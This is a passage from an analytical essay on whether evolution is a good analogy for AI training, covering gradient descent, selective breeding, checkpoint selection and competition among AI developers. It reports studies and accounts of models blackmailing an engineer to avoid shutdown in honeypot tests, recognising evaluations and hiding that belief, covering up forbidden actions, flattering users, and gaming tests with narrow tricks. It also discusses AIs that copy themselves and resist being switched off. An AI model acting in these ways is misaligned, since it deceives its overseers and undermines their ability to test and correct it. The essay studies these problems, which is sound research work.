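3. Circumstances changed, and people now pursue those things in ways that don't spread their genes, for example by using contraception.
4. Developers also shape AI by its results, without choosing what goes on inside it.
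5. A trained AI may therefore come to want things its developers never intended, and this may show only when it has new options.

The argument from human evolution relies on a similarity between evolution, which changes populations, and training, which changes a single network. It doesn't treat training as a random draw, as the counting argument does.

Some critics dispute the third step. Humans limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, and foragers generally had fewer children than farmers, who could put their children to work. Small families today may therefore partly reflect evolved desires that respond to circumstances. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a LessWrong post, adds that most people do want descendants who resemble them, and that passing on one's genes amounts to passing on one's traits. A commenter replied that humans have babies at a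 rate well above chance but well below the most they could manage. That seems enough for the argument, which needs only a gap between what selection favoured and what people want.

### A narrow channel and a wide one

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that gradient descent and natural selection both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but that they differ greatly in how much they can learn.

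Natural selection shapes a brain only through the genome, which has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection could add only a handful of bits to our ancestors' genomes per generation. For example, if each parent has eight offspring and only the best-suited one survives, selection has picked one of eight options, which is equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, or three bits. The real calculation is more complicated because genes from the two parents are reshuffled.

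Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it directly adjusts billions or trillions of parameters after each batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it can learn much more from a thousand batches than natural selection encodes in a thousand generations.

How much a network can learn also depends on the feedback. A model learning to predict a 1,000-token text has 1,000 targets. If a developer instead scores a 1,000-token answer only as right or wrong, the reward contains at most one bit. Reinforcement learning can therefore also provide little information per answer, even though it changes a single network by gradient descent.

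Yudkowsky and Soares aren't reassured by the fact that gradient descent can encode more than genes can. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A few genes can't encode a complete guide to deception, so a simple way to make people look like good friends was to make them genuine friends. Gradient descent can encode a huge number of conversational patterns, so it depends less on such shortcuts, and an AI could learn to seem honest without caring about honesty. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect gradient descent to produce different results from evolution even if AIs trained in the same environment as early humans. They also point out that most evolved animals are unlike us in this respect, since lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

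Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that it is hard to foresee what aims training will produce, not that AIs will end up with human desires.

### Learners that start again

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects that natural selection and AI training work on different things. Natural selection changes genomes. Each genome builds a brain that learns throughout its life from rewards and prediction errors. When the animal dies, what it learned is lost, except for what it taught others.

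The usual account of contraception is that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and they now misbehave in the modern one. Pope replies that a modern human is a new learner who grew up in the modern environment. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate "training runs", and it's unsurprising that different experiences produced different behaviour. By contrast, an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards would be a single trained system that meets new inputs.

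Pope's distinction is a little too neat. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, so many of its first users had grown up without it and did face a new option with the same brain. But their brains had never learned from a signal for genetic fitness. They had learned from signals like pleasure, pain and surprise, which the pill didn't change.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds a related view. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people compare gradient descent with natural selection when it looks more like the learning rule that natural selection built into the brain. Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's layout and its reward function. He noted that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and that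 Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. The dispute about AI is therefore partly about how much of human nature is innate.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues that a genome probably can't specify a brain that will reliably want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever its upbringing. Evolution's failure to produce such a brain is therefore weak evidence about whether developers can produce a particular aim by adjusting the neural network itself. It would be stronger evidence if developers could choose only the network's design and learning rate, but nobody tries to instil values that way.

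The objection is about levels, and a process can have the two levels that Pope describes without having a population. For example, a computer could mutate a single learning rule, let it train a new network from scratch each time, and keep the mutation if the network did better. Conversely, evolution strategies score many copies of a model but change the model's parameters directly. A reply to CuriousApe11 pointed out that evolution may become the better comparison if future systems do a lot of *meta-learning*, in which training produces a system that then learns for itself.

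### Dogs, hens and cannibal insects

A 2026 proposal compares AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose the training data and the rewards. We judge dogs by what breeders wanted, not by whether they care about genetic fitness, and most dogs are friendly to people.

| Process | What improves | What the process adjusts | Source of the standard |
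|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A population | Genomes | Surroundings, including other organisms |
| Selective breeding | A population | Genomes | Breeders |
| Human learning | One individual | Connections in a brain | Inherited rewards, plus experience |
| Gradient descent | One network | Parameters | Developers |

Breeding matches AI training in the last column but not in the two middle ones, because a breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear and can influence a dog's brain only through its genes. Human learning matches in the middle columns but not in the last, because people can't easily choose what their brains find rewarding. The proposal allows for these limits, but under it the directness of gradient descent is a reason for more optimism than dog breeding alone would justify.

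Selective breeding has also produced unintended results. *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir, who mentions two cases. Insects selected for small group size evolved to eat larvae rather than to breed less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer.

These failures have different causes. Suppose four peaceful hens lay five eggs each per week, for a total of 20. A bully lays six but reduces each of her three neighbours to three, for a total of 15. A breeder who keeps the best layer in each coop will keep the bully. This failure requires rivals, since the bully gains by harming the hens she is compared with. Plain gradient descent on one network involves no such rivals, so it has no counterpart to the bully.

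The insects didn't need to harm rivals to score well. The experimenters selected for small groups, and eating larvae makes a group small. A developer who trains one network to meet a badly chosen standard can have the same problem.

### A sweet tooth without selection

The central inference from evolution is that a process can produce things whose goals differ from what it rewards. Part of this inference holds even without a population, as a very small network shows.

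Suppose a network estimates the calories in food from two readings, x1 for calories and x2 for sweetness. Its output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. In all the training foods, the sweetness reading is three times the calorie reading. For a food with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the right output is 1, so the loss is (w1 + 3w2 − 1)².

Training starts with both parameters at zero. The slope for w2 is always three times the slope for w1, because the sweetness reading is three times as large. With small enough steps, gradient descent therefore ends at w1 = 0.1 and w2 = 0.3. The output is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and the loss is zero.

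Now the network gets an artificial sweetener, with x1 = 0 and x2 = 3. The sweetener has no calories, but the network outputs 0.9. The network came to rely mostly on sweetness even though every training step reduced the error and there were no rival networks. By Sourbut's argument about small mutations, a randomly mutated network would take the same path on average.

The network doesn't want anything, so the example shows only that a target doesn't determine which of several matching features a network will follow. But a target can also fail to determine the aims of a system that does have them. Byrnes points out, without relying on evolution, that a model trained with some reward function won't necessarily aim to maximise it, or even know what it is. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts this weak form of the argument.

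We can't learn much from human evolution about how often this gap appears. The answer depends partly on how we describe the target. Simplicia compares humans with cows, which we say farmers breed for milk rather than genetic fitness. By the same standard, we could say that natural selection favoured humans who found mates, gathered food and made allies, all of which people still want to do. This description makes the human case look less alarming, but it doesn't change how people behave when they get a new option. For AI, we need to know how a particular kind of training affects behaviour in new situations, whatever we call its target.

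### What the loss cannot distinguish

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on the claim that training responds only to outward behaviour, which doesn't require a population either. The calorie network would also have had zero loss at w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, where it ignores sweetness. Both versions have slopes of zero, so plain gradient descent would not change either. Backpropagation uses a network's internal values to calculate each step, but it starts from an error measured only at the output.

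Weight decay responds to an internal property of the network, the size of its weights, but not to whether the network follows the right feature. The squared weights sum to 0.1 in the version that relies on sweetness and to 1 in the version that relies on calories, so weight decay would favour the sweetness version, which follows the wrong feature.

Developers, however, can look at more than the loss. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened the internal signal associated with being tested, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

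Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and trained one model to translate another's internal activity into text. A second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the text, so training rewards translations that preserve information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't write this down.

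Natural selection has no counterpart to a developer who looks inside a model and changes its training. So the inference holds for the loss but not for the whole process of making an AI. But if developers trained a model to produce reassuring translations, the translations would become one more output, and the model might learn to produce them without improving in other ways.

Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful for understanding models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

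### Whether complex aims are hard to instil

Another inference is that if evolution couldn't make humans care about something as complex as genetic fitness, developers will struggle to make AIs care about human welfare. This inference depends heavily on how evolution works. Genomes are small, selection adds information slowly, and until recently humans had no concept of genetic fitness for a desire to attach to. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty and welfare from text before developers try to shape their conduct.

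But having a concept is different from caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that you don't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. A model can likewise predict a kind person's words without being kind.

Doomimir argues that if a good future requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, only about one set of goals in 10^30 will do, and he doubts that current methods are precise enough. Simplicia replies that a wider range of goals may be acceptable. She also argues that evolution gave sparse feedback, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the right output.

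The calorie network shows that having examples that separate the intended feature from the others that usually accompany it matters more than having many examples. A million more foods with the same ratio of sweetness to calories would leave the parameters at 0.1 and 0.3. If the developer adds a single sweetener with a target of zero, only w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 fit all the data, and further training reaches them. Separating the features is easy when there are two, but much harder when the developer doesn't know which other features a model might follow, or can't safely create situations in which those features and the intended one don't occur together.

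### When ability jumps

Some versions of the evolutionary argument add a further claim, known as the *sharp left turn*. Human abilities grew slowly for a very long time, then grew enormously within a few thousand years while our genes hardly changed. An AI's abilities might likewise suddenly outpace the training meant to keep it safe.

Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let humans pass on some of what they learned, rather than to a sudden large improvement in brains. At two updates per second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection makes one. In most animals, all that learning is lost at death. If human culture preserves one part in 10,000 of it, and each brain update is worth as much as one step of evolution, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

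Of these inferences, this one is the most closely tied to populations, because individuals in an evolving population die and new learners replace them. But strictly, the leap depends on the loss of learning rather than on competition. Gradient descent doesn't discard what a network has learned after each step. Developers often train new models from scratch, but Pope notes that each leading model uses far more computation than the last, so keeping what earlier models learned would give far less than a billionfold gain.

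The clearest counterpart to a mortal learner's knowledge is what a model learns within a conversation, which is normally lost when the conversation ends. If copies of a model saved these lessons and shared them, they would have something like culture. But developers already put vast resources into training the model's parameters, so we have less reason to expect the enormous untapped potential that Pope finds in the human case.

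Pope thought rapid progress might come from AIs that do AI research or gather their own training data, but he expected it to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. He also listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic clash between any pair, except mainly for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. These predictions may be wrong, but we can check them on AI systems without knowing what happened to early humans.

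### The opposite error

The evolutionary analogy may make training look too much like selection, but the transformational picture can also mislead. Comparing a trained network to Lamarck's giraffe wrongly implies that every step towards a target makes the network want that target a little more.

That doesn't follow, because "directed" describes how the procedure chooses each change, not the network's goal. Training moved the calorie network towards correct answers about calories, but the network ended up tracking sweetness.

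Doomimir calls this mistake the "naïve mirroring expectation". It can make people too optimistic, if they assume that a model rewarded for helpful answers must want to help, or too pessimistic, if they assume that it must want the reward and will eventually seize control of whatever supplies it. Either assumption could be true of a particular model, but neither follows from the fact that training raised the reward. The model might instead pursue something that usually accompanied the reward, or have learned habits that don't serve any single aim.

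Simplicia agrees that the expectation is foolish, but she doesn't conclude that training is uncontrollable. She thinks we can learn which data and methods lead to which results. For example, she guesses that a model trained to predict text will predict text without scheming to make it easier to predict. Doomimir answers that a model trained to please people will naturally look fine to them. To settle such disagreements, we need experiments on how trained models behave in situations unlike their training data.

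### How alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, run at Anthropic mainly on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiments used *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that offer a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage a rival's research or frame somebody for a crime.

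They first tried the obvious remedy of training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar temptations, but this barely helped. They then generated examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values. Finally, they tried examples without any temptation for the AI, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misbehaviour on honeypots |
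|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant declines a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

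Training without demonstrations had similar success. It used documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, few if any of which resembled the tests. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against both errors. The model trained on examples of declined temptations often failed to decline them in very similar tests, even though every example showed the right behaviour, so a network does not automatically take on the aim its training data seem to express. But training on reasons changed behaviour in quite different situations, so the results of training aren't beyond prediction or control either. The results don't prove that the models came to want different things. Kutasov and colleagues also found a difference between what a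 model said Claude believes and what it said it believes itself, which suggests that the training hadn't fully worked.

The same training can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow. Two models given identical alignment training afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described.

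In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This gives some support to Pope's expectation that alignment techniques keep working as models become more capable, though a model 4.7 times as large is a modest test.

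Lindsey's December 2026 update is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reports are compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had shown that some training generalises well and that the most obvious kind does not. But Lindsey's update suggests that the successes with older models haven't solved the problem for newer ones.

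### Evidence or analogy?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that such evidence makes the analogy obsolete, because evolution may have been a sensible guide to AI in 2005 but we now have AI systems to study. The post compares this to estimating a war's death toll. The fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people is a reasonable basis for a guess about the next war, but it would be absurd to rely on it for a war already under way, because almost any direct report about that war is better evidence.

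For current models this seems right. The experiments measure how particular kinds of training affect particular models, while human evolution is a single case with a different learning process. Even the part of the analogy that still holds is no longer needed as evidence, because the model trained on 10,000 examples of declined temptations misbehaved even though it saw only good behaviour in its training data.

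It's harder to say how much the evidence applies to future models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned". He wrote that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. But he remains very worried about the future, as he says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

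Doomimir would say that evolution still matters here, because it is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence with aims of its own. But uncertainty about future models doesn't make human evolution a better guide to them. Evolution still differs from training in the same ways, and we can at least study how results change from one generation of AI models to the next.

Doomimir's other complaint, that trained models are bound to look good, is more serious because it applies to the direct evidence itself. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios much like the honeypots and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. It had also learned to recognise tests. Its low blackmail rate was therefore weak evidence about how it would behave elsewhere, and researchers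 discovered this by examining the model and testing it more widely.

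## Developers choosing among finished models

AI companies usually train many networks, save several versions of each, and discard nearly all of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a public chatbot ranking, calls it "very common" for a developer to end a project with several candidates that are about equally good overall but excel at different tasks. Because the developer chooses among existing candidates and rejects most of them, a variational account can explain part of what the released model is like, even if gradient descent shaped every candidate.

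### Runs, settings and saved versions

Before a large training run, developers compare *hyperparameters*, which are settings such as the learning rate that gradient descent does not adjust. During the run they save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. Afterwards they compare checkpoints, and often whole runs, and keep a few.

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes one such choice, for a model that shortens the material a coding agent has to read. The developers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and compared the last five on 100 examples unlike the training data. The five checkpoints' accuracy in dropping material differed by at most three percentage points. The developers released step 2,000 because it was the only checkpoint that passed all four of their tests on real work, although step 2,200 looked best on the published scores.

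Developers may also choose a compromise between abilities. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes saving a checkpoint of a Japanese language model every 250 million tokens. The developers kept the checkpoint that best balanced finding details in long texts against writing Japanese well, rather than the one best at finding details.

An AI can also choose among finished models. In one run in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an AI agent mixed the weights of two trained models in a 25 to 75 ratio, and the resulting model solved 12 of 50 tasks. An average of three checkpoints solved 10, and a 30 to 70 mixture solved 5, so the agent kept the 25 to 75 mixture. The score of a model that solves about a fifth of such tasks will vary by about three from one batch of 50 to the next, so the gap between 12 and 10 is little evidence that the mixture was better than the average.

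Choosing among checkpoints adds a test that plain gradient descent lacks, because a developer can return to an earlier version and abandon its descendants.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, made this kind of choice part of training. In one common version, the computer works as follows:

1. It creates a population of networks, for example 40, with different random weights and settings.
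2. It trains each network by gradient descent.
3. From time to time, it scores each network on the measure the developers care about, which can differ from the loss.
4. It overwrites each network in the bottom 20% with the weights and settings of one drawn at random from the top 20%.
5. It multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

Suppose five networks score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, for an average of 60. Gradient descent raises each score by 2, and the average rises to 62. The computer then replaces the worst network, now at 52, with a copy of the best, at 72, and the average rises to 66. Of the 6 points gained, 2 came from gradient descent and 4 from copying. In the Price equation, the 2 points are the transmission term and the 4 points are the selection term.

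The mixture is close to Darwin's 1872 account of the giraffe. The gradient steps are directed, while the changes to the settings are undirected.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the method with training the same number of networks separately, from random settings, and keeping the best. On 15 levels of a three-dimensional game environment, the best network's average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance. On StarCraft II it rose only from 36% to 39%. They also tested the parts of the method separately on four of the game levels, with 20 networks. Their published scores give these averages:

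| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 58 |
| Copying and varying only the settings | 43 |
| Copying only the weights | 55 |
| Both | 68 |

On these four levels, neither part helped on average without the other. Four levels are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that the method does more than find good settings.

Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for two of their experiments. In both, every final network descended from a single initial one. Each overwritten network takes all its weights from one other network, so the number of founding lineages can fall but never rise. Copying also lets the rest of the population benefit when one network happens to find a reward early.

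Population-based training also selects networks by their current performance, so it favours whatever helps sooner and can end up with worse networks. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-made schedules, by contrast, often keep the learning rate high for much of training.

### Lucky runs and narrow tricks

Suppose a developer trains 20 networks that would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and tests them on 100 questions. By chance, the highest scorer will get about 78 or 79 right. It will still get only about 70% of new questions right, so choosing it does not improve accuracy.

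If the networks differ in true ability, choosing the top scorer helps. Suppose their true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The top scorer will then get about 80 on the test, an apparent advantage of ten points, but its true ability will be about 73, so only three of those points are real.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* measured this effect on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for release scored 1059 and 1097.

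The study also found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. If all 27 had been identical, and the first experiment's margins of error are typical, the best would have scored about 22 points too high by luck alone. Meta's variants presumably differed, so Meta may also have selected for real improvements.

A narrow trick can do more harm than luck. Suppose each training run has a 5% chance of producing a network with a habit that gets a top score on the developer's test but is useless or harmful elsewhere. A developer who trains one network has a 5% chance of releasing one with the trick. If the developer trains 20 and releases the top scorer, the chance rises to 64%, the chance that at least one of the 20 has it. The test played no part in training, so no gradient pushed any network towards passing it. The trick arose by chance, as a mutation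 does, and the developer favoured it by choosing the top scorer.

Testing on new questions will reveal a network that scored well by luck, but not one that relies on a trick if the new questions share the flaw the trick exploits. Leaked questions cause a similar problem. The developers of Soofi S, described in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), accidentally trained it on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science test. Its score on part of that test rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% across checkpoints, much like its scores on other tests, and the developers didn't notice the leak until outsiders inspected the data. Here gradient descent did push the network towards the answers, but anyone choosing a checkpoint by that score would have risked favouring the one that had absorbed the most leaked material.

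Choosing among finished models may still be safer than training them on the same test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, uses a hypothetical set of 100 models, of which 10 are aligned. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the others. Nine aligned and nine misaligned models therefore pass, so if a developer discards every model that fails, each remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains models to pass, and a small change is enough to turn a failure into a pass, the chance stays near 10% because the misaligned models have learned to pass too.

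The arithmetic is right, but the benefit depends on how common aligned models are and how much more often they pass the test. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, discarding failures raises the chance to just about 2%. A commenter adds that the methods for producing the models may succeed or fail together, so there may be no good model to find. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that training and testing are not cleanly separate, because ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment. The post acknowledges that developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, so their models can gradually come to fit the test.

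### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to both the model's training and OpenAI's decision to release the model.

In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before release, the new model did well on the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway.

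The trial with users measured, among other things, the same kind of thumbs-up that training had rewarded. Developers are unlikely to catch a fault when they choose between models using the signal that caused it. The expert testers' doubts were useful because they didn't come from that signal.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Companies also compete with one another, and customers decide which of their models spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that this competition will favour selfish AIs. He starts from three conditions that Lewontin set out for natural selection, and argues that AIs will meet all of them:

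1. *Variation*: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will want different AIs.
2. *Retention*: later versions resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt old models, and even when they train from scratch they reuse designs and data.
3. *Differential fitness*: some variants spread more than others. People will copy and imitate the AIs that work best.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will tend to do better. Similarly, people are more likely to shut down an AI that is easy to switch off than one that daily operations have come to depend on.

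Hendrycks calls an AI's behaviour "selfish" if it spreads the AI's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. He includes an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed. But this definition is so broad that a harmless model that spreads because people find it useful nearly counts as selfish too. Lewontin's conditions imply only that traits that help AIs spread will become more common. The alarming conclusion also requires evidence that harmful traits help them spread.

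Hendrycks argues that competition limits developers' ability to choose unselfish AIs. A company that picks a safer but less capable model may lose to one that doesn't, so he sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

### Wild animals and dogs

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are only minimal. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*, which places evolving populations along dimensions such as how faithfully traits are copied, whether success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes to an individual tend to have small effects on its fitness. *Paradigm* cases, such as most wild animals, score highly on many dimensions, unlike *marginal* cases such as most computer viruses, which copy themselves but have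 no source of variation.

Boudry and Friederich think AI development is far from a paradigm case of natural selection. Engineers can redesign a system in large leaps, and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the systems' lines of descent. Above all, people with foresight decide which systems to build and keep. The table applies these points to four cases.

| | New variants | Source of inherited traits | What decides which ones spread |
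|---|---|---|---|
| Wild giraffes | Mostly small, undirected differences | Parents | Surroundings |
| Dogs | Mostly small, undirected differences | Parents | Breeders |
| AI models under human control | Planned changes, sometimes large | Earlier models and rivals' ideas | Developers, customers and regulators |
| AIs that copy themselves unsupervised | Copying errors, or changes the AIs make | The AI that made the copy | Surroundings, unless the AIs plan it |

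Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, by using the minimal one to show that natural selection applies to AI and then drawing conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. They add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people also breed fighting dogs and could choose the deadliest military AI.

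Breeding is a better comparison for this level than for gradient descent itself, because developers, like breeders, choose among individuals that already exist.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must erode safety. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded it, and nuclear power became safer too. They admit that AI has a wider range of uses and is harder to understand, but don't think either fact makes selection favour selfishness.

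The charge of switching definitions seems right. The aviation example is less convincing, because a plane crash is obvious to customers, whereas users mostly liked the flattery in the GPT-4o update. People's choices favour safety only when they can recognise danger and care about it. Still, OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored the earlier version, which blind selection cannot do.

The two sides also disagree about deception. A selfish AI that understood how people choose models might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this explanation circular, since the AI must already be selfish to want to hide it. That is a fair objection to the claim that selection would create selfishness from nothing, but training might produce a deceptive model for other reasons, and selection could then favour it, as it favoured the narrow trick. Boudry and Friederich accept that deceptive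 AI could be catastrophic, but don't count it as Darwinian unless selfishness builds up over many generations.

### AIs that go feral

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AIs began to copy themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, they would resemble domestic animals that have gone feral. Selection could then favour AIs that preserve themselves, seek dominance and resist being switched off, as Hendrycks fears. This competition could arise by accident, or somebody could set it up deliberately.

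Copying alone would not be enough for selection, which needs inherited differences, because digital copies can be nearly perfect. Boudry and Friederich also suggest that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own successors, in which case selection would still not be blind. That is not very reassuring, since AIs could plan successors that people would not want.

### How much choice could contribute

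Picking one model out of 20 provides about as much information as four or five yes-or-no answers, and picking one out of a million provides about as much as 20. Feedback from training text provides far more, so the choice among finished models can't account for much of what a model knows or how it writes.

Choosing among finished models can determine whether the released model has a particular trait, if the candidates differ in that trait. A single choice among 20 runs raised the chance of getting the narrow trick from 5% to 64%. But if every candidate flatters users equally, choosing among them can't change how much the released model flatters. And if a trait appears in one run in a million, the chance that any of 20 runs has it is about one in 50,000.

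Choosing among finished candidates probably has a modest direct effect on a single release, limited to a few traits. The effect can grow when developers build each model on the one they last chose, or reuse the data and rewards behind it. Over many generations it could be much larger, though nobody seems to have measured it. Choosing a reward is especially powerful because gradient descent then trains the new model on it at every step.

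To measure how much the choice contributed to a model's behavior, a developer would need to test every candidate, including the rejected ones, on questions that weren't used to make the choice. If the candidates flatter users in 10% of answers on average and the chosen one does so in 16%, training accounts for the 10% average and the choice for the other six percentage points.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) separates luck from real differences with a method that needs fewer resources. It splits 100 prompts into random halves 200 times, each time picking the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other. This would not detect a trick that works on both halves, so a developer would also need a different kind of test.

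To see what developers' choice among finished models contributed, outsiders would need the scores of the models they rejected. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the results of every variant a company submits, including private ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) goes further in one respect by opening up the whole process of building its models, from first plans to final versions. Such a record can show the effect of choice only if it includes the runs the developers abandoned.
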